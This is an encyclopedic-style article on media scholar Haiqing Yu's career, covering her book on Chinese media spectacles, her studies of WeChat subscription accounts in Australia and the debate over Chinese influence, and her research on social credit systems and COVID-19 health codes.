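# Haiqing Yu: career and research on Chinese media and automated decision-making

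## Doctoral work and early research on Chinese media, to 2009

Haiqing Yu is Professor of Media and Communication at RMIT University in Melbourne. She studies digital media in China and in Chinese-speaking communities elsewhere. She also works on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of data and software to make, or help to make, decisions about people. Yu uses the term broadly and includes systems that still depend on staff entering data by hand. She is a chief investigator of the Australian Research Council (ARC) Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), one of the senior researchers who share formal responsibility for the centre. According to the Leiden Asia Centre's *Haiqing Yu profile*, she co-leads a project at ADM+S on language and cultural diversity. The ARC, a government body, funds the centre and most of Yu's larger projects. RMIT University's staff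 profile, *Professor Haiqing Yu*, lists funding for the centre from 2020 to 2027 and an ARC Future Fellowship, a research grant to an individual, from 2021 to 2025.

### Education and first posts

According to the author note in her first book, *Media and Cultural Transformation in China* (2009), Yu had a PhD in cultural and media studies from the University of Melbourne and was working in the School of Languages and Linguistics at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney.

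Yu probably also worked at the University of Tasmania. The university credits *Media and Cultural Transformation in China* to its School of Humanities, along with two journal articles and a book chapter from the same years, and its research report lists the book under Asian Languages and Studies. Universities usually claim publications this way for their own staff, but the records include no job title or employment dates. Tasmania dates the book to 2008, while the publisher, Routledge, gives a copyright date of 2009. Both dates would fit if the book came out in late 2008, around the time Yu moved to Sydney.

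Yu's articles from this period are mostly about how people in Chinese cities used cheap new ways of communicating. She wrote about text messaging in *The Power of Thumbs* and about blogs in *Blogging Everyday Life in Chinese Internet Culture*. In the blogging article, she reports that China had 59.1 million internet users in 2002, second only to the United States, and 123 million by June 2006, which was still only 9.4 per cent of the population. The online "urbanites" in these articles were therefore a small and fairly privileged part of the country, as Yu generally makes clear.

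### The argument of the first book

In the book, Yu rejects the view that Chinese media are only a tool of communist propaganda, but she does not claim that markets and the internet have set them free. The Party-state (the Communist Party together with the government it runs) still uses the media to promote a national identity suited to the period of market reform that began in 1978. Yu thinks it does so effectively, because a big media event lets the authorities combine social, cultural and political resources in the name of national rejuvenation. But journalists, city residents and even a banned religious movement can report or retell the same event in ways that dispute the official account and serve their own interests. The two sides also borrow from each other, so Yu looks for accommodation between them as well as conflict.

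According to Yu, specialists had already begun to drop the view of Chinese media as only propaganda during the previous decade, but she thought they had missed culture and history. Most theoretical work on Chinese media dealt with political economy, meaning ownership, markets and state control, while critical theorists who wrote about Chinese modernity paid little attention to the media. Yu wanted to join the two literatures. She also accepted that media reform had helped the Party modernise its propaganda system, so the book can't be read simply as a story of liberalisation.

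The book's unifying concept is the "media spectacle". Yu applies it very broadly, both to grand occasions, such as Hong Kong's return to China in 1997 and Beijing's successful Olympic bid in 2001, and to ordinary people using phones and the internet to express themselves or to protest. This lets her analyse a state television gala and a chain of text messages together. It also makes it hard to say what would fall outside the concept, and a reader may wonder whether the term adds much to the analysis of the text messages.

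Her method is close reading of material that includes news reports, television programmes, videos, newsletters, internet postings and text messages, in Chinese and English, along with on-site observations. This method can show which themes official broadcasters pushed and how other people reworked them, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people believed any of it.

### Four cases, from state television to a banned movement

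The main actors in the book's four cases are, in order, the state, journalists, city residents and Falun Gong. The cases run roughly from the most official use of the media to the least.

The state's case is the celebration of the new millennium, which China Central Television (CCTV), the national broadcaster, marked with a special programme called *Meeting the Year 2000*. Yu treats the celebration as a media event in a fairly strict sense, because the organisers planned it in advance, television carried it live, and it interrupted everyday routine to bring the whole nation into one celebration. It was the last in a series of such events, after the return of Hong Kong in July 1997 and of Macao in December 1999.

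Yu examines how the countdown shaped ideas of time. Chinese thinkers had spent much of the twentieth century hoping for an end to *chiru* (humiliation) and *luohou* (lagging behind). A countdown to zero promised both that end and a new beginning, which was also a return. In what Yu calls "rejuvenation millennialism", China's coming greatness repeats an earlier golden age, so progress becomes cyclical rather than linear. This idea is politically useful to the Party. If modernity first happened in the West, China is a latecomer and has to compare itself with other places. The idea of an earlier golden age lets China compare itself with its own past instead, and the Party can present itself as the agent of a national recovery while saying less about socialism.

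Yu finds a mix of nostalgia, nationalism and consumerism in the millennium celebration, and says that it accommodated counter-narratives from intellectuals and the general public. In other words, the event absorbed dissenting accounts of history. It is therefore good evidence for the part of her thesis about state power, but rather thin evidence for the part about contestation.

The 2003 outbreak of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) is a harder test because the authorities had something to hide. The disease first spread in the southern province of Guangdong. Nieman Reports' *Medical Reporting* attributes the near-silence in early coverage partly to a change of Party leadership and the approach of war in Iraq, which dominated the news. The near-silence was also partly deliberate. Some outlets later reported more extensively. Nieman Reports' *Lessons From SARS Coverage* describes investigative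 reports, published on 15 May, about infection in Inner Mongolia, Anhui, Hebei and rural areas of other provinces, with an analysis of what was wrong with rural medicine. English-language programmes for foreigners also had more freedom than the Chinese-language press.

Huang's *Party journalism vs. market journalism* suggests that this did not amount to much independence. Huang compared SARS stories in the *People's Daily*, the Party's own paper, with those in *Beijing Youth News*, which depended on the market. The two papers handled news about leaders, medical workers and the public differently, but both basically followed the Party's strategy on what to publish and what to suppress.

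This is evidence against a strong version of Yu's claim, though I doubt she held that version. She borrows a description of Chinese journalists as watchdogs on Party leashes and, at the same time, underdogs within the system and lapdogs of political and business elites. A journalist in that position may gain some freedom in one story and obey in the next ten. Neither two newspapers nor a handful of bold investigations can establish how often each happened.

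In the case about AIDS and SARS, Yu turns from reporters to their audience. She had covered the same subject in a journal article, *Talking, Linking, Clicking* (2007), whose title describes how people talked on radio and television, linked up with others in person and online, and clicked the keys of phones and computers. China staged its largest AIDS campaign up to then on World AIDS Day, 1 December 2002, and within months people across the country were wearing masks against SARS. People had good reasons to discuss both diseases at a distance, since AIDS carried a heavy moral stigma and SARS was highly contagious. Yu observes that they increasingly communicated in writing, through channels that were cheap, convenient and relatively free. She calls the result a quiet cultural revolution of information rather than ideology, especially among the urban middle classes.

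*Internet press freedom and online crisis reporting*, a study of six news websites during the epidemic, gives a much less cheerful picture of the Chinese internet. The Hong Kong sites acted as "interactive crisis managers", while the mainland sites served as the government's "online agent of containment", though they also provided warnings, education and a network of support. This is compatible with the finding about private messages, because an editor at a licensed website answers to censors in a way that someone texting a relative does not. But the website study does show that the technology was not freeing by itself.

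Falun Gong is the case furthest from the state. It is a spiritual movement built around *qigong*, a practice of breathing and movement, and the Chinese government banned it as a cult in 1999. Most writing on Falun Gong dealt with its persecution. In an early piece, *Falun Gong's counter media campaign*, Yu found the movement's worldwide protests equally interesting, as a new culture of protest. The book chapter compares the state's media campaign with the movement's. State media called Falun Gong an "evil cult" and its followers either cultists or dupes of its founder, Li Hongzhi, while the followers presented Li as a modern prophet. Both sides campaigned for years in old and new media, and Yu describes the output of both as propaganda.

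That even-handed word is useful because it stops the reader from equating "non-state" with "truthful" or "democratic". But the case only partly supports the general thesis, because Falun Gong fought much of this war across national borders, with media that Beijing did not control. It is evidence that a banned group could contest the official story before an international public, but much weaker evidence of how much room there was to do so inside China.

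### Media citizenship and two deaths in 2003

Media citizenship is Yu's term for taking part in public affairs by discussing and circulating information through the media, especially online. She set out the idea in *From active audience to media citizenship* (2006) and developed it in a chapter of the book. She treats citizenship as fluid, dependent on people's position and how they see themselves, and no longer only as a legal status granted by institutions. Yu argues that for some parts of Chinese society, helping to circulate lay knowledge about social and political issues is equivalent to exercising citizenship.

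She examines this through two deaths. In March 2003, police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a young graphic designer who had moved there for work, because he did not have a temporary residence permit. He died after a beating in custody. The rules that allowed his detention, which Yu calls the anti-vagrancy laws, let police hold people who were in a city without the right papers and send them back where they came from. Li Siyi, a three-year-old girl in Chengdu, starved to death alone in a locked flat after police detained her mother in June 2003.

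The *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a commercial newspaper in Guangzhou, broke the story of Sun's case in late April. Readers spread it online, where people argued about it, mourned Sun and signed petitions. In May three young legal scholars petitioned the national legislature to review the rules. In June the government abolished them and replaced them with a system of voluntary shelter. Yu argues that online discussion, petitions and protests can influence public opinion, check authority and even challenge the government's political agenda, and her main evidence is the abolition of the rules.

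Sun's case is fairly good evidence that this *can* happen. The government abolished a two-decade-old national rule within two months of a newspaper story, during an enormous public outcry. It is much harder to say how much credit belongs to the people online. The newspaper did the reporting, for which officials began investigating its staff in March 2004. Legal scholars supplied an argument that the government could act on. China also had a new premier, Wen Jiabao, who had taken office in March 2003 and had his own reasons to look responsive. To separate these causes, one would want cases where the online outcry was just as loud and nothing changed, or where the rules changed without an outcry. Yu picked two cases that had drawn great attention, so her article cannot show how often outcry fails.

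Li Siyi's death cannot help explain the abolition, because Wen signed the order replacing the rules on 20 June 2003 and the girl's body was found on 21 June. Her case can support Yu's other claim, that the media cultivate an awareness of rights. People who had never met the family said publicly that the police had a duty of care. That is a real change in how people talk about the state, even when no law follows from it.

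Yu also tends to treat the influence claim and the citizenship claim as one, though they need different kinds of proof. If circulating information is exercising citizenship, then a person who forwards a post about Sun Zhigang has exercised it even if no official notices. No government response could confirm or refute this, because it is a proposal about how to use the word "citizenship". It may well be a good proposal in a country where voters have no say in who governs. In the book she adds the case of Li Jiaming, the pen name of a man who published an online diary about living with HIV. She also goes further, calling new media an important institution in their own right and treating their users as co-authors of the news.

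I think Sun's case itself provides the strongest objection to Yu's argument that we can no longer think of citizenship as a formal and institutional given. Police locked Sun up because he lacked a document, even though he was a Chinese citizen in his own country. The repeal of a regulation protected later migrant workers. Online discussion may have helped to bring about that repeal, but the repeal changed formal status, which in 2003 still determined whom the police could detain.

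## Research on Chinese-language platforms and the move to RMIT, 2010 to 2023

Apart from the chapter on Falun Gong, Yu's early work was about people inside China. *Sex in China* (2015), which she wrote with Elaine Jeffreys of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), also covered only the mainland. In Digital Asia Hub's *Interview with Haiqing Yu*, she says that her interest later expanded to digital media in "global China", including Chinese-speaking communities in Australia and the Asia-Pacific. One reason was that the Chinese government and Chinese companies were going overseas. Another was that "Chinese" had become harder to define, since it means different things to different migrants and, in the West, often raises suspicion of "Chinese influence".

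Yu describes looking beyond mainland China as central to her research for about a decade, but the grants that funded most of this work date from 2018 onward. RMIT University lists her on three ARC Discovery Projects. UTS led *Chinese-language Digital/Social Media in Australia: Rethinking Soft Power* (2018 to 2023), Curtin University led *Digital China: From Cultural Presence to Innovative Nation* (2019 to 2020), and the University of Queensland led *Digital Transaction Platforms in Asia* (2022 to 2026). Yu also held her own fellowship to research social credit.

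### Appointment and rank at RMIT

Yu probably moved from UNSW to RMIT in 2018. Her profile on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, lists her as "Professor, RMIT University" from 2018 to the present.

The year The Conversation gives is plausible, but the rank is almost certainly wrong for Yu's first few years at RMIT. The original byline of her *China in a Time of Change*, an essay that includes a story she collected in July 2019, lists her as Associate Professor and Vice-Chancellor's Principal Research Fellow in RMIT's Digital Ethnography Research Centre. Her publisher still called her Associate Professor in December 2020. *Prof Haiqing Yu appointed to Chief Investigator at ADM+S* (Dela Cruz, 2022) announced her new role on 1 December 2022, by which time she was a full professor and still held the Vice-Chancellor's fellowship. RMIT therefore probably promoted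 her between December 2020 and December 2022, and The Conversation seems to have applied her later title to her whole time there.

### How a subscription account works

Yu's main collaborator on Chinese media abroad is Wanning Sun, a professor of media and communication at UTS. Most of their joint work is about WeChat, the Chinese company Tencent's app for messaging, publishing, payments and services. The version for mainland China is called Weixin. A WeChat subscription account is much like a newsletter inside the app. Its owner can send followers one batch of up to eight articles a day, and followers can repost them to friends and chat groups.

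*WeChat subscription accounts (WSAs) in Australia* (2021), by Yu and Sun, explains why nearly all WSAs in Australia are registered as Chinese accounts. People who register through the international version of WeChat can only get a "service account", which can publish about once a week. Almost all recent migrants and students from China arrived with Weixin already on their phones, and Yu and Sun say that Weixin users cannot see these foreign accounts, although other researchers say that Tencent lifted this barrier in 2018. Even without the barrier, a news outlet has a strong reason to want to post daily, so Australian outlets find a Chinese company or citizen to register an account for them.

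Australian public figures and institutions did much the same. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, had an account in the name of a Chinese citizen, and Tourism Australia registered one through its office in China. When Morrison later lost control of his account, Yu complained on the website Pearls and Irritations that the press had simplified a complicated story about a "hijacking" to fit an anti-China narrative.

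The top-ranked account in the 2021 study, SydneyToday, began as a service for students. Stan Chen and Roc Zhang, who had come to Sydney to study, started posting rental listings, job openings and removalist services on the Chinese microblogging site Weibo in 2010. They added a website in 2011. In 2013 they set up a company in Nanchang, in southern China, and almost immediately used it to register a subscription account. The account had more than 500,000 followers by the time of the study, while the most established Chinese-language newspapers in Australia claimed a circulation of about 10,000 at best.

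These outlets earn most of their money from advertising. Any account with 500 followers can let WeChat place an advertisement under each article and be paid for views and clicks. Owners also sell advertising space directly and write infomercials for 500 to 500,000 yuan each, depending on how many followers they have. They can earn more from reader tips, paid courses, online sales and events.

One SydneyToday article advertised a renovation company through a story about brothers who spent $750,000 on an unsellable house and sold it seven months later for $3 million. It drew 9,541 views in a week, above the account's usual 7,000 to 8,500. Yu and Sun report that most of these businesses have large sales teams, often larger than their editorial staff.

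### The 2021 study

In her first book, Yu had found research on Chinese media too narrowly focused on political economy. With Sun, she used that approach herself, asking who owned and funded the accounts and which rules applied to them. They examined the 50 top-ranked accounts aimed at Australia during one week in July 2019, interviewed editors, and surveyed Mandarin-speaking migrants twice, with 646 and 927 participants.

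Private Chinese companies had registered 31 of the 50 accounts, and individuals with Chinese identity cards had registered 14. Two belonged to Chinese state-owned companies, two belonged to the Chinese offices of Australian public bodies, and one had no registration information. Advertising fully supported 31 accounts and partly supported another 11.

Yu and Sun then took ten articles from each of the ten leading accounts. Thirteen of the 100 were infomercials. Of the 87 news articles, 55 were about Australia, 16 about China (including Hong Kong) and 16 about other places. In a later article, *Chinese-language media in Australia* (2023), they report that 74 of 87 posts, apparently the same sample, were translations of English-language news from Australian outlets. These were translations only in a loose sense, since editors typically combined several reports and added their own commentary.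 The editors cared more about whether a story would mean something to their readers than about accuracy.

Those readers are mostly first-generation migrants who want to know about life in Australia. Many dislike seeing China criticised even if they do not support the Communist Party. One editor told Yu and Sun, "We are attacked by both sides". Patriotic readers complained about anything that sounded like criticism of China, while others complained that there was none.

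Editors also have to satisfy WeChat, whose automated filters and human censors check articles before publication. WeChat can delete an article afterwards or close the account, often without explanation. Forbidden subjects include anything that goes against China's policies on national security or religion, or that "distorts" Party history. Chinese rules also reserve original news reporting for organisations with a state permit, but WeChat enforces this loosely for accounts run by Chinese people overseas, as long as they keep to local news and avoid sensitive subjects.

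Yu and Sun conclude that the owners are best understood as "transnational entrepreneurs". The owners avoid criticism of China to protect their businesses, and they are limited by Tencent's technology and China's regulations rather than by direct intervention from any authority.

The registration figures are the strongest evidence because they cover nearly the whole sample. The surveys are weaker. Yu and Sun recruited participants largely through WeChat and Facebook, so it is unsurprising that 92 per cent of respondents in the first survey used WeChat hourly or several times a day. More than 85 per cent of participants also had a degree. Public records and a week of articles are a poor way to detect direct intervention, such as a phone call from a consular official to an editor.

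### Business decision or Beijing's influence?

Yu and Sun were answering writers such as Clive Hamilton, whose book *Silent Invasion* (2018) claims that the Chinese government has taken over Chinese-language media in Australia. They objected that such writers did not explain how the control worked.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank, made a much more detailed case for the influence view. With funding from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, Joske, Li and colleagues (2020) investigated 24 media companies in *The influence environment*. They found evidence of Party ownership or financial support at four. Executives from at least 12 had belonged to "united front" groups, through which the Party cultivates allies who are not members. Seventeen had taken part in a forum for overseas Chinese media that united front agencies organise. In 2016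 an editor at a pro-Party publication told the *Sydney Morning Herald* that consular officials had instructed businesses to move their advertising away from outlets that did not follow the Party line.

The two teams agree on much. Both describe registration in China, vague rules, self-censorship and a taste for sensational stories. In The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, the ASPI researchers rely on Yu and Sun's work for the claim that WeChat is the most popular news platform among Chinese Australians, so that claim has the same weakness as the surveys.

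They interpret the shared facts differently. Yu and Sun see SydneyToday's company in Nanchang as a way around Tencent's posting limits. Joske and colleagues see a presence of this kind in China as something the authorities can threaten or reward, which can be true of the same company without contradicting Yu and Sun.

Calling self-censorship a business decision doesn't settle the argument either. According to a briefing from Sun and Yu's project (UTS, 2021), outlets must comply with Chinese censorship if they want to maximise profit and minimise risk. If so, the Party has little need of loyal editors. An editor who drops a story to keep an account open has made a commercial choice, but readers still don't get the story. Yu and Sun have good evidence about editors' motives, though much of it comes from the editors themselves. Joske and colleagues make a stronger case about how self-censorship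 affects what appears in print.

The two sides contradict each other on funding. In the 2023 article, Sun and Yu accept that some accounts promote Chinese government interests, but write that these businesses are "not funded by any government". That claim is too broad. WeSydney, the second most popular account in their own survey, is registered to a subsidiary of China News Service, a state news agency under the Party's united front department. Joske and colleagues cite a report that the company behind WeSydney received money from a Chinese government office. They also traced a joint venture between its owner and a Hong Kong company that the same office had set up. The venture bought an eight-storey office building in central Sydney for A$15.1 million, where the media company has its office. Joske and colleagues suggest that the building may subsidise the media company, but do not show that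 it does.

Yu and Sun's platform-based explanation cannot fully account for omissions on SydneyToday's website, because WeChat's censors do not control the site. In 2020 police searched the homes of a New South Wales politician and one of his staff during a foreign-interference investigation. According to Joske and colleagues, the website translated English-language reports of the searches but left out paragraphs that explained why foreign interference had become a concern or mentioned the staffer's united front links.

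Readers' tastes might explain the cuts, or the editors may have prepared one version for both WeChat and the website. Political sympathy is another possibility, since Chen was listed as a vice-president of a united front group until late 2018. But the website apparently left up readers' comments in favour of democracy in Hong Kong, which would be unusual for a politically loyal outlet. Comparing many stories on the website with their WeChat versions would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Yu and Sun left detailed content analysis for later work.

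In their 2023 article, Sun and Yu are most convincing when they argue that a lack of criticism of China is not evidence that migrants are acting for China. Editors told them that they also avoided stories about relations between Australia and China because they feared being called instruments of the Party. Critics' accusations may therefore cause some of the silence that they cite as evidence of influence.

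Sun and Yu also claim that most first-generation Chinese Australians are neither active conduits nor passive receivers of propaganda. Their 2019 survey gives this some support, since 65 per cent of respondents got news about Australia from mainstream Australian media and only 15 per cent from official Chinese media. But the survey questions they report were about where people found news, so they provide little evidence of what people believed, a gap also present in Yu's first book.

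The disagreement leads to different policy recommendations. Joske and colleagues want Australia to hold WeChat to the same standards as American platforms, and to stop it operating if it refuses. Yu opposes a ban in *Should WeChat be banned?*, writing that Australia would be copying tricks "from the CCP's playbook" if it imposed one. Yu and Sun (2023) acknowledge that WeChat uses algorithms to enforce political censorship, especially during political events, but argue that its news accounts have limited impact on people who do not follow them. That argument offers little reassurance, because 60 per cent of respondents in their 2018 survey named subscription accounts as their favourite source of news.

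Sun and Yu brought their research together in *Digital Transnationalism* (2023), which its publisher describes as the first book in English on Chinese-language digital media in Australia. Yu also wrote a 2022 chapter on Chinese-language subscription accounts in the United Arab Emirates.

### Platforms in Asia, personal shoppers and older users

Yu wrote a broader book, *China's Digital Presence in the Asia-Pacific*, with Michael Keane of Curtin University, Elaine Jing Zhao of UNSW and Susan Leong of Monash University Malaysia. The publisher dates it to December 2020, though some library catalogues give 2021. It covers Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Australia and New Zealand. Keane, Yu and colleagues (2020) argue that commercial platforms from companies such as Tencent and ByteDance can spread Chinese culture more effectively than government-supported media, but that this does not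 necessarily give China influence. Audiences in the places they studied were widely ambivalent about China's political messages and received its popular culture unevenly. The final chapter shares its title with the Curtin-led ARC project, "From Cultural Presence to Innovative Nation".

In 2022 Yu and L. Li published *Chinese digital platforms in Australia*, an article on the platforms' markets, politics and governance, in the journal *Media International Australia*. The same volume included a short piece by Yu and J. Xu on internet regulation under Xi Jinping.

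Yu has also written for a general audience about *daigou*, people in Australia who shop on behalf of buyers in China. Her first article on them discussed the mixed feelings that press reports had stirred about the Chinese presence in everyday Australian life. In a later one for Pearls and Irritations, she argued that the trade was past its peak by the time of the COVID-19 pandemic but survived because companies were gradually absorbing the freelance shoppers into their own sales channels. Like the owners of subscription accounts, daigou are migrants who make a living from differences between two markets. These articles are opinion pieces and much less substantial than her research with Sun.

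Yu's research returned to mainland China with *Mobilizing care?* (2023), an article written with G. Zhang and Larissa Hjorth, a scholar of mobile media at RMIT. It is about WeChat's role in the family ties of older people in Wuhan households and in the informal care that relatives give one another.

Yu told Digital Asia Hub that she won't write about a platform until she has used it for a long time, and that she joins its groups openly. Getting her university's ethics approval to interview people through WeChat had become a "big headache". She had also found people in China more suspicious of strangers than in the early 2000s, and worried about the effect on the quality of her data.

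## Studies of social credit and health codes, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Yu extended her research from what people could publish and read on WeChat to systems used to decide whether someone can board a train or enter a shop. She began with social credit, a set of Chinese government programmes, many of them local, that record whether people and firms comply with rules and reward or penalise them.

### How social credit works

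China has never had a single social credit score for every citizen. *China's social credit score*, published by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, describes a fragmented system that uses little digital technology and mostly concerns businesses.

The social credit system's main tool is the blacklist. A court or regulator lists someone for a serious violation, and other agencies then add penalties. The best-known list is for people who disobey court judgments, often by not paying a debt. They can't fly or take high-speed trains, and their children can't attend expensive private schools. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* puts the number of people on this list at about nine million in 2024. Red lists name people and firms that the authorities consider trustworthy, such as outstanding young volunteers. Those listed get faster paperwork and other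 advantages.

Some cities also run points programmes. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas count 19 among about 330 cities, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary of their research. They studied a city they call Meritown. Every adult there starts with 1,000 points and gains or loses points under 389 rules. People in the top grade get a discount on heating, while police monitor those in the bottom grade.

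The central government has since restrained these programmes. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, ordered that local points could be used for rewards but not penalties. At the end of 2020 the government limited blacklists to severe violations of the law, and most local experiments closed or lapsed. Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong known for its compulsory scores, made its scheme voluntary.

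In March 2025 the Communist Party and China's cabinet, the State Council, issued 23 measures to unify the system. The NDRC conceded that rules were still inconsistent and that agencies shared too little data. The measures still did not create a universal score, as Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reported. A plan from March 2026 deals with evaluating firms, and Backer's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) reproduces a translation of it. A national law has taken much longer. The NDRC published a draft in November 2022, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026.

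Officials have made more progress on "credit repair", through which people and firms that have met their obligations can apply to come off a list. The State Council's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025) gives the responsible authority three working days to decide. If it agrees, the government's Credit China website stops showing the record. However, *No Easy Way to Repair Credit* (2026), a commentary on the People's Daily website, explains that repair changes a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired" without deleting the history.

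In his Caixin column *Can "Credit China" Cure Every Credit Problem?* (2026), Liu Xinhai criticised a video in which a well-known professor lumped together public credit records, bank credit reports, court blacklists and ratings on internet platforms.

### Choice and the Beijing gate cameras

In her 2019 essay for Pearls and Irritations, *China in a Time of Change*, Yu argued that Western commentators exaggerated how totalitarian the social credit system was. She wrote that it varied from place to place, relied more on rewards than on coercion, and had the support of most people in Chinese cities. Many of them saw it as similar to credit ratings abroad and were irritated by dystopian stories about it.

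Yu herself worried that people required to hand over personal information, including biometric data, might well care about privacy but had no way to refuse the state or the platforms. Michael Keane, her co-author on the book about the Asia-Pacific, commented under the essay that people in China had long been used to the *dang'an*, a personal file that affects their advancement, and that social credit was arguably a digital extension of it.

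Yu illustrates the limits of control with a story she collected in Beijing in July 2019. The managers of a residential compound announced that one gate would be for entry only and another for exit only, and that new cameras with facial recognition would enforce the rule. They said the order came from a higher authority. Residents faced a much longer walk and tried to negotiate, but failed. They organised in their WeChat group and made anonymous calls to the local government. A week later the security manager agreed to leave the one-way sign up and turn the cameras off. Residents went back to using the main gate in both directions, knowing that the deal might not last.

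The residents won a real concession, but the story has little to do with social credit. The cameras were there to enforce a rule about a gate, and Yu does not connect them to anyone's credit record. Nobody in the story challenges a score or gets off a blacklist. Yu tells it in the second person, asking readers to imagine themselves as a resident with a high score and a place on the red list. This makes it hard to tell which details came from residents and which she added to make the character typical.

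The story fits her argument about choice. The residents never gained a right to refuse facial recognition. They had officials who might listen, which is useful but much less secure than a right.

Yu was less careful about scores in the essay, writing that the system "uses algorithms to allocate credit scores" to individuals, businesses and institutions. Her imagined resident has no idea how the algorithms work. In *Living in the era of codes*, her 2022 article on health codes, she instead wrote that "there is no singular system" through which the central government rates each person, and that social credit can be quite low-tech.

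These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a city can score its residents without a national score, and the essay mentions local variations. But the essay could easily leave a reader thinking that algorithms scored most people in China, and the later description is much more accurate. In Meritown, the rules were a written list of points, and staff of village and residential committees reported everyday matters such as how people disposed of rubbish.

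### The Future Fellowship

The ARC funded Yu to study social credit in more depth through her Future Fellowship, grant FT200100100. She told Digital Asia Hub in an interview that she wanted to find out how individuals and communities live with their local systems and how much power they have to respond. She also wanted to study social credit as a way of governing, or "governmentality", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the methods and habits of thought by which authorities guide people's conduct. On this view, social credit is "not a system" but a flexible set of practices that differ between places. Some have real effects, while others only give the appearance of carrying out a plan from above.

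This helps to explain why Yu included gate cameras in an essay on social credit. If the term covers a general style of governing, it can include a dispute over cameras. But using the term so broadly makes it harder to say what would count as evidence about social credit in particular. The term "media spectacle" in Yu's first book had a similar problem.

### The "data state" objection

Cheung and Chen (2021), in *From Datafication to Data State*, are much more worried than Yu. They define a data state as one that can comprehensively monitor, evaluate and control its subjects by turning their lives into data, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy. They argue that China could become one if the government fully combined the three functions of social credit (financial ratings, enforcement of rules and promotion of official values) and connected them to its other data systems.

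Cheung and Chen accept that the system is fragmented, so local variation does not rebut their criticism. Their main concern is that once one authority blacklists someone, other agencies accept its finding without investigating the case again and add their own penalties, even if the offence has nothing to do with their work. By October 2020 national authorities had issued more than fifty agreements to penalise people on one another's lists. Under one agreement, a person who lies about being a blood relative of their spouse when registering a marriage cannot register a company with customs as an authorised trader.

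Cheung and Chen argue that this makes punishment disproportionate by design. The label "untrustworthy" applies both to people who can't pay and to people who won't. They also think resistance would be "impractical" in a data state, because people would depend on the system for their livelihoods.

Developments since 2020 give Yu some support. The government has not achieved the integration that Cheung and Chen feared, and many local programmes have closed or lost their penalties. Cheung and Chen also give a better example of public pressure than Yu's gate cameras, because it involved a dispute about scores. In 2010 people in Suining County, Jiangsu, resisted a programme that penalised low scores, which may be why later programmes rarely penalised them.

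But negotiation by residents explains only part of the retreat. According to The China Story, legal scholars had criticised the blacklists for restricting citizens' rights, and the central government reined in the local programmes. The court blacklist survived. Some companies were on it for failing to pay a fine of just 500 yuan, and their executives could not fly or leave the country. Unlike the Beijing residents, they probably had no one they could telephone for an informal exception.

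Yu was right that local authorities adapt, but they do not always adapt to what residents want, and their flexibility can hurt residents. Meritown's officials could change the points more easily than the law, and during the pandemic they quickly added a ten-point penalty for not wearing a mask. Two-thirds of the political offences on their list involved petitioning the local government, which is legal but which local officials often discourage, as Stanford SCCEI notes.

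### How the health code produced a colour

The health code reached far more people than any city's points programme. It was a green, yellow or red QR code, usually on a phone, that controlled people's movement in China during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tencent launched one in Shenzhen on 9 February 2020. Two days later Alibaba launched another in Hangzhou through its payment app, Alipay, having adapted a tool for monitoring its own employees. Other cities and provinces soon had their own versions.

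Yu explains that the Hangzhou code combined what people reported about themselves with three kinds of data:

- Spatial data showed where a person had been.
- Temporal data showed how often they had been to a COVID hotspot and how long they had stayed.
- Relational data showed who their close contacts were.

A green health code let its holder move freely. Yellow meant seven days of self-isolation, and red meant 14 days of compulsory quarantine. If one passenger's code changed from green to yellow, the codes of everyone else on the same bus or plane could change too.

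Yu opens the article with a story that went around her WeChat groups in August 2021. A flight from Xining could not land in Lhasa because of bad weather, and air traffic controllers sent it to Chengdu, then a high-risk area. Passengers protested, because a stop there would turn their health codes yellow and keep them out of Tibet. The captain told them to leave their phones off. They did, flew on to Lhasa, and still had green codes when they landed. Whether or not it happened exactly like this, the story shows that people understood well a weakness of the code, which used a phone's location as a stand-in for its owner's.

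It is unclear how the apps weighed the three kinds of data. Human Rights Watch (2020) complained that the criteria were unclear and that the app secretly shared people's locations with the police. Yu reports complaints from people whose codes turned red even though they had stayed home for more than two weeks. Travellers had to register for a new code in each region because the local systems did not share data. The central government launched a national code on 29 February 2020 and told local governments to connect their systems to it by February 2021, but some were slow to comply.

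### Older people and the features added for them

People without smartphones, many of them old, poor or disabled, had no code to show. Yu describes a video of a driver putting an old man off a bus even though the man had paid his fare. In an official survey she cites, 27.2 per cent of people who did not use the internet said they could not enter or leave public places because they had no code. This was their most common difficulty, ahead of being unable to pay in cash.

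These cases caused a public outcry. In late 2020 the State Council told businesses and public services that they could not refuse cash, and that scanning a code must not be the only way into a building. Authorised staff could check a person's status from an identity card instead. Technology companies also changed the apps. In the Sichuan version, which Yu examined most closely, users could add the codes of up to five family members or download a code that worked offline for a week. Another function, "help others get health code", let a stranger bring up someone's code by typing in that person's ID number. Some apps gained a "care mode" with larger type and voice commands.

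Yu sees these changes as evidence that the authorities and companies could adapt, and that ordinary people could make a harsh system more humane. She ends with a young woman's account of a bus ride in late 2021. The driver forced an old man off the bus because the man could not show his status. The driver then sobbed, and the old man was almost in tears. The woman found the man's code on her phone while the bus waited, and he held her hand until her stop.

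This touching story also shows how little the State Council's instructions had achieved on that bus. About a year after they were issued, an old man still needed a helpful passenger to make his journey. Yu discusses the function she used only as a form of help, but it apparently also let anyone who knew a person's ID number look up their health status.

### What the health code study rests on

Yu compared 12 local health codes and read policy documents from the central and provincial governments. She and two research assistants in China went through each function of the apps on their own accounts. Ten of the codes came from her private WeChat groups, whose members included childhood friends, former classmates and academic colleagues. She used them with the owners' permission. She also read tens of thousands of social media posts over two years. The assistants conducted 25 interviews for a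 related project on older people's digital lives and care within families, ten in Wuhan in 2021 and 15 in Chengdu in January and February 2022.

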